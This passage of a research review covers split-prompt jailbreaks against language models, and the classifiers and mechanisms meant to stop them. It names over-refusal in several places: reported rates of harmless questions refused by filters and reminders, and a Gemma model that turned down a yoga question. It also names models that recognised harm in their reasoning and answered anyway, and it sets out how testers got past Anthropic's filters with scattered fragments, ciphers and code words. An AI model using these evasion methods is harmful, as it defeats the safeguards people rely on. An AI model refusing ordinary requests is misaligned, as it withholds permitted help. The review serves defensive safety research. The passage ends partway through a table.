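A reasoning trace is the text a model writes to work through a request before it replies. Fu and colleagues publish nine traces from GPT-oss-20b, all for one software-exploitation request presented in three settings at three levels of reasoning effort. The low-effort traces are a few lines long. In each, the model identifies the procedure and lists what to include, but doesn't consider whether to answer.

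At medium effort, the model refused in two settings. In the third, it raised legal and ethical concerns, recalled a rule against helping with wrongdoing, decided that an educational framing made the answer acceptable, and wrote the partial answer that scored 4. At high effort, it refused in all three settings. In those traces, the model typically sketches the steps of the forbidden answer first, and only then turns to its rules, debates whether they apply, and refuses.

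These examples fit the experiment's broader pattern, in which traces at higher effort more often included a statement of the harmful purpose and ended in a refusal. To sort the failures, Fu and colleagues drew on categories from *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which separate failing to recognize harm from recognizing it and answering anyway. At low effort, the failures on split requests came mainly from traces with no sign that the model recognized the harm.

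Mao and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. They gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection that doesn't scatter requests through long documents. In nearly 80% of the unsafe replies they analysed from Qwen3-32B, the model identified the risk in its reasoning trace but then justified answering. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 93.7%. Across the models they examined, more than half of these reversals involved adding a warning and answering anyway.

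So the usual point of failure seems to depend on the attack and on how much the model reasons. The low-effort result needs some caution, though, because a trace of about 50 tokens has little room for a remark about harm, and a model might register the danger without writing it down. The traces show what the model worked through in words, but they are weaker evidence of everything that influenced its reply.

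### A reminder to consider the combined information

Fu and colleagues found that reasoning effort helped, and so did a system prompt telling the target to consider, before replying, whether the combined information could cause harm. The table shows the average safe rate on split requests and the share of harmless but sensitive questions that each model refused outright.

| Target | Safe, no reminder | Safe, with reminder | Harmless refused, no reminder | Harmless refused, with reminder |
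|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

The gains are large for a measure that takes so little effort. The reminder didn't increase needless refusals on GPT-4.1, but it did on the other two models. With the reminder, GPT-5.2 refused almost six times as many of the harmless questions, which would annoy people whose work involves sensitive subjects.

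A similar warning did much less to stop Jigsaw Puzzles, but that attack also pressed the target to comply and could retry. The long-document attack used a neutral question, and no attacker rewrote the fragments after seeing the reminder. The results in the table are therefore closer to a best case for this defence than to an estimate of how well it would work against someone trying to defeat it.

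### Agents that retrieve the fragments

The main experiment in *Divide and Inject* splits an unauthorised instruction, such as one to send private data to an outsider, into two fragments and places both in the same long content that an agent retrieves. Across seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack, the attack succeeded in 61.4% of cases, compared with 32.8% for a similar attack that stated the instruction whole. These fragments were tailored to each target, but fixed fragments succeeded only 5.1% of the time, so scattering an instruction through a document is not enough by itself to make most agents follow it.

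## Filters that read the whole exchange

More reasoning and a reminder in the system prompt both rely on the target model to recognize the request that the fragments form. A developer can also run a separate classifier that monitors the conversation and blocks harmful content. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published detailed tests of this approach. Its first system used one filter for the prompt and another for the response, and split requests were among the attacks that got past them. Anthropic then tried a single filter that checks the response together with the prompt.

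### Separate filters for the prompt and the response

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system. Its classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of what they should allow and block. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many example conversations, some of them translated or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers then train other language models on these examples to act as classifiers.

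The input classifier reads only the prompt, and the output classifier reads only the response. The output classifier updates its estimate of harm with every token, so it can stop a response partway through. The researchers knew that an attacker might get the target to answer in a code that nobody could interpret without the prompt, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up such codes.

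In the first large test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safety training. None of the 113 strategies they submitted worked on all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict to use.

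Sharma and colleagues also re-ran a sample of the participants' prompts with parts of the defence removed. With safety training alone, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave a useful answer to only 16% of these prompts, probably because the participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the filters.

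A later version was more practical. On automated tests with chemical weapons questions, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and used 23.7% more compute. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, this increase was not statistically significant.

The post also reports a week-long public demo in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods included using ciphers and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

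### Scattered requests and disguised answers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in this design. One was that attackers could use the payload splitting of 2023 inside a larger document, scattering a request through harmless material to get it past the input classifier. In the cake example, the attacker would paste in a long program in which one function returns "how to", another "bake" and a third "a cake", among functions that do ordinary work. The attacker would then tell the assistant to join the returned text and answer it.

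The other weakness was in the output classifier. Suppose the attacker tells the assistant to call flour "sand", butter "wax" and the oven a "kiln". The recipe then looks like instructions for making bricks and contains nothing that a filter reading only the response would flag. An attacker can combine this disguise with a scattered request to get past both the input and output filters.

Having to reassemble a split request makes the target model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, using graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Each question has four answer options, so guessing would score 25%, and an attacker using the second method would get little of the model's expertise. The gap between the two attacks is more worrying, because it suggests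 that a better-designed attack could preserve more of that expertise.

### What the exchange classifier adds

The exchange classifier first reads the prompt and can block it. If it doesn't, the target begins to respond, and the classifier checks the prompt and the response so far after each small batch of tokens. If its estimate of harm passes a set threshold, the system stops the response.

Reading the whole exchange helps with disguised answers because the response alone may not contain enough information to judge it. Instructions for heating sand and wax in a kiln are harmless after a question about bricks, but they are a cake recipe after a prompt that sets up the attacker's code. Even a very capable output classifier has to block both or allow both, because it receives the same text in each case. An input classifier can detect the code, but word games and puzzles also use codes, and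 blocking them all would annoy many people. Only a classifier that reads both the prompt and the response can allow the brick instructions and block the cake recipe.

A scattered request is different because the prompt already contains all the fragments, so an input classifier that was good enough at reassembling them could catch it without seeing any response. The response makes detection easier because the target has by then put the fragments together, and its answer shows what they were for. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the target began to respond, since the way it rejoined the fragments resembled ciphers that the classifier had learned to block. An instruction not to write out the request, as in Jigsaw Puzzles, should be less useful against a filter that also reads the response, because a plain answer would still reveal the subject.

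The researchers paid outside testers to attack both designs. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight questions. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a system with separate filters and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half. Four of the 13 strategies worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found only one such strategy against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

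With so few successes, the improvement is uncertain. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have accounted for two or fewer of the 15 successes about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the one that checked responses in the old system, so some of the gain could come from its greater capability. The researchers could have tested this by giving the larger model the response alone. Special training can't explain the gain, because they used their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier without retraining it. They also counted all successful attacks together, so the result doesn't show how much protection improved against scattered requests specifically.

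### Cheaper first checks

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate filters because it read every response with a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute by adding a smaller exchange classifier that checks all traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to the larger one. The small classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. This system used less than a fifth as much compute as the original exchange classifier, though most of the reduction came from a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier.

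They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As the target processes each token, it produces a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of these and turns it into a harm score. This adds almost no computation because the target has already produced the activations. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

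Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange, but an exchange labelled harmful may begin harmlessly, especially when the request is split. The long program in the cake example looks like any other program until the recipe appears. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give such openings a middling score, because some of them lead to harm and others don't.

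The researchers' solution starts by averaging the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, which stops one odd token from causing an alarm. If *z*ₜ is that average at token *t*, the training error there gets a weight of

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ)

where the sum runs over all the positions in the exchange. Positions that the probe considers harmless have low scores and therefore count for very little. The probe can score the ordinary functions as harmless and raise its score only when the recipe begins, with hardly any penalty for the earlier low scores. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it.

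In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger exchange classifier. The system combines their scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the combination did better than either alone, apparently because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares all four systems and shows how much computation each uses relative to the separate filters.

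| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

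Together, the three systems that read both sides had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the separate filters, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. This combined result is better evidence for reading the whole exchange than any single row. It isn't conclusive, because the classifiers also improved in other ways, and the researchers changed half of the questions and the rewards partway through. They also began giving testers sample questions and marking guides, which should have made the later systems easier to attack.

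Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no strategy that worked on all eight questions. They had also found none for the two-classifier version, but according to a footnote, experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's failure to find one for the final system is therefore only moderately reassuring.

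### False refusals

Anthropic's web post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system uses about 1% extra computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. The post describes this refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% from the sample of 5,000 conversations. In the table, the separate filters refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is only about a third. Both intermediate systems in the table refused less traffic than the final one.

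An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how the filter affects the people most likely to trigger it. Most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry or biology, so a classifier could often refuse a chemist's questions and still have a tiny overall refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues saw refusals increase more on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the probe, tested alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

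Harmless fragmented text could cause similar trouble. Code is often fragmented, and legal or technical documents often define a term many pages before using it. A filter that flagged text just for being scattered would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. An exchange classifier should do better because it can base its decision on what the target model does with the pieces, but the published refusal rates don't separate code or long documents from other traffic.

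### Restating the request in plain English

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* proposes a defence called the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, which reassembles the request before judging it. A model first rewrites the incoming prompt, including any images, as a plain English instruction. For example, three images reading "bak", "e a ca" and "ke" would become "Explain how to bake a cake", where the cake stands in for something harmful. The system then sends the rewritten version to the target model. If the target refuses, the user gets the refusal. If it complies, the system discards that answer and has the target answer the original prompt. The method needs no new harm classifier because it relies on the target's existing safety training, which works best on plain instructions.

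The researchers tested it on GPT-4o with the two image attacks that had worked best on that model. They compared it with NeMo Guardrails, an open toolkit from Nvidia.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 13% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| Structure Rewriting Guardrail | 6% | 17% |

The rewriting stopped most of the attacks but raised false refusals by 4 percentage points. That is about seven extra refusals among only 180 harmless inputs, so the estimate is imprecise. All of those inputs also used the attacks' unusual image formats, so the increase on ordinary prompts could be much smaller.

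This approach has an advantage over a small classifier because the same model did the rewriting and the answering, so the rewriter should usually be able to reassemble any request that the target can. But every harmless prompt requires three calls to the full model, and the user has to wait for at least the first two before the real answer begins. The published test didn't include attackers who knew about the rewriting. Such an attacker could add instructions that lead the model to restate the request as something innocent.

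### When the filter can't do the reassembly

A filter can miss more attacks when it is given more of the conversation. The same paper tested filters on harmful requests in a word-substitution cipher spread over several turns. NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed 45.5% of attacks when it checked each message separately and 62.2% when it also had the earlier conversation. The researchers' own filter, a simple prompt that had GPT-3.5 classify each message, missed 5.2% without the earlier conversation and 17.5% with it.

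When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, both filters caught every attack. But NeMo Guardrails then also flagged 96.1% of harmless conversations in the same cipher, so it was evidently reacting to the format. The researchers' filter flagged only 2.1% of these, though it flagged 35.7% of harmless conversations that contained toxic words. A useful filter needed both a more capable model and instructions that directed it to the conversation's meaning.

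An exchange classifier has some of the same weakness, because it is usually smaller than the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues used Claude Haiku models to guard the larger Opus and Sonnet models. An attacker can look for a puzzle that the target can solve and the filter can't, and then have the target answer in an equally difficult code. The probe may help because it reads the activations of the model that does the reassembly. However, the researchers tested it on recorded jailbreaks cut to at most 20,000 tokens, so the results don't cover fragments scattered through the much longer documents that Fu and colleagues used.

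### Adoption and outside tests

Li and colleagues wrote in the 2024 DrAttack paper that providers rarely filtered outputs, because filtering adds delay, although Kang and colleagues had already encountered an output filter in OpenAI's products in 2023. Delay is now less of an obstacle, because a classifier can check the response while the target is writing it, and a probe adds almost no computation. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI protect Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with layers of filters, and that other developers, including Google DeepMind, have promised similar defences. They also found little earlier research on how secure these layers are.

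When a filter checks a response as it appears, the user may see the beginning of a harmful answer before the filter stops it. A software error made this worse in the first test of Constitutional Classifiers by letting participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. One participant submitted what at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

The most serious outside result is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced in February 2026. This automated method develops universal jailbreaks using only information about whether the defence blocks each input. The institute believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and it also got past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. For Anthropic's defence, the institute cites a record of more than 3,700 hours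 of human testing with one full success. Those figures match the public demo of 2025, so the result is stronger evidence against the separate filters than against the exchange classifier. Still, it shows that an automated search can quickly defeat a defence that resisted human testers for months.

The method has to send many inputs that the filter blocks before it finds one that works, and a provider could look for accounts that do this. Anthropic makes a similar point about its demo, where it left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and update the classifiers when it finds a weakness. These measures would also help against DrAttack and DRA, which both adjust their prompts after failed attempts.

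All of Anthropic's published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the requests in the split-prompt studies concern other kinds of harm, so a classifier trained only on these weapons would probably let them through even if it reassembled them correctly. Developers can write a new constitution for another subject, but the line between allowed and forbidden content may be harder to draw. For example, a request to find a flaw in a program could come from a criminal or from the program's owner, and the response won't show which.

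## Why refusal misses a request the model has reassembled

A filter can miss a split request because it can't put the fragments together. The target model often answers even though it can. When Fu and colleagues tested models with harmless fragments, the models recovered the request nearly every time, so being able to reassemble a request doesn't ensure that a model will refuse it. The wider research on jailbreaks offers four possible explanations.

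| Explanation | Why the model answers | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Safety training covered whole requests and doesn't extend to split ones | Splitting works even without pressure to comply |
| Competing objectives | An instruction about the form of the answer outweighs refusal | The same instruction works on a whole request |
| Shallow alignment | The model starts answering before the reassembled request has had any effect | Refusal returns if the model reasons before it answers |
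| Harm not connected to refusal | The model registers the harm, but no refusal follows | Its internal activity shows the harm even when it complies |

One model could fail in several of these ways at once.

### Safety training that covers only whole requests

Wei and colleagues argue that a model's safety training covers less than its general training. General training gives the model abilities that nobody set out to teach, such as reading Base64 or joining the halves of a word, while safety training uses far fewer and more ordinary examples. The model may therefore understand a prompt that relies on one of these abilities without having learned to refuse anything like it. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation and list payload splitting as an instance. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

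Wei and colleagues' main example only partly supports mismatched generalisation. In the Base64 attack, encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, as mismatched generalisation predicts, but doing both was by far the most effective. They infer from this that the model's own partly decoded answer helps to trigger refusal, an effect that does not depend on how familiar the request looked.

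Several results suggest that splitting a request weakens refusal even without pressure on the model to comply. In the Jigsaw Puzzles experiments, splitting the question raised the attack success rate by about 60 percentage points on both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, much more than the opening instruction did when the question was left whole. In the long-document tests, the rate of safe responses fell by 40 points or more even with no added text, although nothing in the prompts pressed the model to comply.

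Fu and colleagues also came close to a direct test when they compared a small open reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions that other researchers had given extra safety training, called SafePATH and STAR-1. The table shows how often each model gave a safe reply and how often it refused harmless prompts from a separate test set.

| Model | Safe, whole requests | Safe, split requests | Harmless prompts refused |
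|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both kinds of training eliminated unsafe replies to whole requests but left many to split ones, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The training partly carried over to split requests, raising the safe rate by 48 points with SafePATH and 21 with STAR-1. Some of that rise could reflect a general reluctance to answer, since both versions also refused many harmless prompts. Reluctance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the two versions refused harmless prompts at similar rates but their safe rates on split requests differed by 27 points.

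Mismatched generalisation is hard to refute as an explanation because developers seldom publish their safety training data. Whenever a model fails to refuse some form of request, one can suppose that the form was missing from the data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tries to make the idea testable by combining attacks. It hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time will succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training. But a combined attack usually also puts more pressure on the model to comply, so its success wouldn't show whether the unfamiliarity or the added pressure was responsible.

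### Instructions that compete with refusal

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can write a prompt in which these aims conflict. One of their attacks instructs the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model tends to obey, since the phrase looks harmless and training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions. Once it has written the phrase, a refusal would be very unlikely to follow in ordinary text, so the model goes on to answer. Another attack forbids the apologies and stock phrases that refusals usually contain.

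Wei and colleagues checked that the content of these instructions mattered, not just their presence. When they replaced the enthusiastic phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers it had given before. When they reversed the rules in the other attack, so that the prompt encouraged apologies, GPT-4 produced no harmful answers.

Competing objectives best explains why Jigsaw Puzzles works on GPT-4, where the opening instruction succeeded in over 90% of attempts even when the question was not split. It also fits the results on Gemini-1.5-Pro, where fragments without the pressure to comply worked in fewer than 2% of attempts. The steering in DRA plays a similar role, especially on Vicuna and Mistral. The one-letter answers in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* isolate the effect more cleanly because the questions were never split.

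But competing objectives can't be necessary for a split-prompt attack to work. The long-document attack worked without instructions that create them, and fragments with only the bare Jigsaw Puzzles instruction worked in half of attempts on GPT-4o.

### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its reply. They tested this on Llama 2 and Gemma with 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

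They then took the base models, which had no safety training, and forced each reply to begin with a refusal. Without the forced opening, the base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and the base version of Gemma to 85.4%. When replies had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Ordinary text rarely follows a refusal with the thing refused, so a model can look safe after learning only to begin its replies with a refusal.

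To find out whether safety training actually takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave the same harmful answers, one token at a time, to the base and safety-trained versions of each model. At every position they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)]

Here *P*(*v*) is the probability the safety-trained model gives token *v*, *Q*(*v*) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. *D* is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. *D* was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so a few words into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model's predictions were close to the base model's. When the researchers supplied those first words, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than half.

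This is unsurprising given how models are trained. Example replies seldom start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where the model earns rewards for its own replies, a model that always opens with an apology hardly ever reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training does not penalize what it would write there. The problem has continued since the models of 2024. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the words of an unsafe answer at each position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, a new training schedule suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, on average across three models.

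Qi and colleagues show that refusal mostly happens at the start of a reply. But a model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so it could in principle put the fragments together by then and refuse at once. This shallow alignment can therefore explain why a model doesn't refuse a split request only if the model has not fully combined the fragments when the reply begins.

The reasoning-effort results support that assumption for some models. GPT-oss-120b refused far more split requests when it wrote more reasoning first, especially in long documents. DrAttack's effect on the opening words of a reply is also consistent with shallow alignment.

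The idea that a model can refuse only in its opening words fits GPT-4o much less well. GPT-4o sometimes refused on receiving the last fragment, before the attacker had asked for an answer, so it had already recognised the request. It also refused more often when it was free to write out the joined question. If the idea were right, using its opening words to write out the question should have made it refuse less often.

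### Harm and refusal inside the model

One can treat a model's activations at a given token and layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts often correspond roughly to directions in that space, so moving the point in a particular direction makes the model represent the text as, for example, more cheerful or more French.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction **r** for each layer and position, and they kept the one that worked best in further tests.

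They then intervened while the model was running. To remove the direction from an activation **x**, they subtracted the part of **x** that lies along it:

**x**′ = **x** − (**r̂** · **x**) **r̂**

where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length one. With the direction removed everywhere, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding **r** had the reverse effect. One Gemma model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

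Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak that adds a tuned string after the request. On a small Qwen model, the string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contributed most to this activity shifted their attention from the request to the string. The experiment tested only one string on one model, and the request was not split.

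The experiments show that the direction controls refusal, but not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", with refusal as a consequence. If harm and refusal were a single signal inside the model, a model that complied with a split request could not have registered the harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, present evidence that models have separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. They studied three open models, reading each at the last token of the user's request and again at the end of the formatting markers that follow it. Removing those markers lowered one Llama 3 model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

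The informative cases were mistakes, in which a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. A harmful request that the model answered looked like other harmful requests at its last token, but like an accepted harmless request by the end of the markers. The model had apparently detected the harm, but the detection did not lead to a refusal.

This resemblance could be a coincidence, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which harm and refusal would push the reply in opposite directions. They described a user's request and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. The model began to switch to "Certainly" when they pushed its activations along the harm direction, but generally kept answering "No" when they pushed along the refusal direction.

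They then took the readings on prompts that had jailbroken the models. Tuned strings and jailbreak templates lowered the refusal signal but often left the harm signal high, while persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both. A detector based on the harm signal caught every successful template on the two Llama models but only 53.5% on Qwen2, and it caught between 42% and 75% of the persuasive prompts. So some jailbreaks prevent refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful, while others keep the model from recognizing the harm.

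Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single direction, but has done less to challenge the finding that models represent harm separately from refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling in small Qwen models, found the refusal signal spread over many directions. The main refusal direction was almost at right angles to the harm direction, as Zhao and colleagues would expect, but predicted the model's decision only slightly better than chance.

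### Signs of harm in disguised and split requests

Neither Arditi and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested split requests, which could behave like the templates or like the persuasive prompts. In the closest study of internal activity, *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, the harm signal for transformed requests was late and weak. This suggests a failure to recognize harm more than a failure to act on that recognition.

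Extra turns alone don't seem to erase the refusal signal, since *ALTSTEER* found it almost as often after a harmless exchange as without one. Comparable studies of fragments spread over several turns are hard to find.

Refusal may also depend on where in the prompt the signal forms. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) tested where an intervention could trigger a refusal, trying each position in 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The effect was strongest just after the harmful content, for instance at the question mark, and had weakened by the end of the prompt. A split request may have no such point, because its last fragment can be as meaningless as "ke". This could be one reason a refusal doesn't form, though the study didn't test it.

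Reasoning traces are rougher evidence of the same problem. Fu and colleagues sorted GPT-oss-20b's replies to split requests in 16,000-token documents by whether the trace showed that the model recognised the harm.

| Reasoning effort | Safe reply | Answered without recognising harm | Recognised harm, warned and answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
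| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

A broken link between harm and refusal can explain only the last column. At low effort, more than three-quarters of the unsafe replies came without any sign that the model recognised the risk, and a drop in these replies accounted for most of the improvement as effort increased. A broken link may matter more in the ordinary jailbreaks that Mao and colleagues studied, where models usually recognised the risk before giving an unsafe reply. The low-effort figures are the least reliable because those traces are so short.

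The harm may also become detectable in a model's activations later, while it is answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that activations at an inserted marker of the model's turn separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers went on. Activations at the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal. If the same holds for split requests, a model could fail to recognise the harm at the start and then fail to act on it once it became detectable.

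### Writing out the request

DRA has the target model write out the reassembled request in its reply, where Liu and colleagues argue that safety training protects the model less. Jigsaw Puzzles forbids this, because Yang and colleagues expected the visible question to trigger a refusal. Both attacks worked, and the four explanations help show why.

Writing out the reassembled request helps a model that has trouble joining the pieces, such as GPT-4o-mini. But it also turns the fragments back into a plain request, the form that safety training covers best, so the attack loses whatever it gained from mismatched generalisation. Whether the model then refuses depends on how easily it can still switch from complying to refusing.

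In DRA, the model writes out the request as part of an agreeable opening. Competing objectives explain why it writes such an opening, and shallow alignment explains why it seldom refuses afterwards. By the time the request is plainly readable, the model has passed the point where it usually refuses. Without the pressure to agree, the same attack almost always failed on Llama 2.

GPT-4o seems to be better at refusing after it has started to comply. The Jigsaw Puzzles attack succeeded half as often when GPT-4o was allowed to write out the reassembled question, even though the prompt still demanded a compliant opening. An attacker therefore benefits from keeping the question out of the model's reply.

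The same explanation fits reasoning models. Qwen-3-4B spelled out the disguised chemical name in its reasoning before it began its answer, so it had not yet written an agreeable opening that would make refusal harder.

The account relies on comparing experiments with different baselines. A simple check would be to test both instructions in one attack, on the same models.

### Which explanation fits which model

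| Model | Best-supported explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Competing objectives | The instruction worked almost as well on whole questions |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Competing objectives, with some help from splitting | Fragments hardly worked without pressure to comply |
| GPT-4o | Mismatched generalisation | Splitting over several turns added 60 points, and writing out the question brought refusals back |
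| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly mismatched generalisation | Splitting added about 60 points, in one message or several |
| Vicuna and Mistral | Competing objectives or shallow alignment | DRA succeeded on over 80% of undisguised requests |
| Llama 2 13B | A combination | Removing any one part of DRA nearly ended the attack |
| GPT-oss-20b at low effort | Mismatched generalisation or shallow alignment | Most unsafe replies showed no recognition of harm |

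Splitting the question within a single message added only about 4 points on GPT-4o, so the request's unfamiliar form must come from spreading it over several turns as well as from splitting it into fragments.

In the cases where splitting itself made the difference, the models failed to recognise the harmful request, as both mismatched generalisation and shallow alignment predict. The reasoning experiments don't show which explanation is right, because extra reasoning should help under either. It delays the answer, which should help if the model starts answering too soon, and it often restates the request in plain words, which should help if the model refuses only familiar forms. A broken link between recognising harm and refusing probably also explains some failures, such as the replies in which GPT-oss-20b gave a warning and then answered, but no published result shows that it is the main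 explanation for split requests on any of these models.

### An experiment to separate the remaining explanations

Llama-3.1-70B would be a good model to test. Researchers can read its activations, and splitting works on it within a single message, so they wouldn't have to separate out the effect of multiple turns. They would give it harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects, each both whole and split, with no disclaimer or fixed opening. They would then measure the harm and refusal signals at every position from the last fragment to the first words of the reply, because measuring only at the end of the prompt could miss a signal that had already faded.

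A strong harm signal without a refusal signal would point to a broken link between the two. If the harm signal were weak, the researchers could strengthen it artificially, as Zhao and colleagues did. If the model then refused, that would show that the link was intact and that the model had failed to recognise the request. The comparison with harmless split requests is essential because strengthening the signal enough can make a model refuse anything. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, strengthening it made a Llama 3 model refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, though the method worked much less well on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

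Researchers could separate mismatched generalisation from shallow alignment by having the model write something before it answers. In one condition, it would restate the request. In the other, it would write the same amount about the fragments without joining them, for instance by listing how many letters each contains. If both conditions restored refusal, the model had needed more time before answering. If only the restatement did, the model had needed the request in a familiar form. In that case, training it to refuse one kind of split request should protect it against other kinds only to the extent that they resemble the training examples.

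## How success varies across model families and sizes

Success rates differ from model to model, as do the explanations for failed refusals. Four studies each tested one kind of split-prompt attack on enough models to compare them. Li and colleagues ran DrAttack on nine models, and Yang and colleagues ran Jigsaw Puzzles on five. Fu and colleagues tested 15 models with fragments placed in documents, and Reza and colleagues sent requests with missing letters to 19. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

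| | DrAttack, 2024 | Jigsaw Puzzles, 2024 | Long documents, 2026 | Missing letters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | People / a GPT model | Llama Guard 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, top score only | HarmBench classifier |
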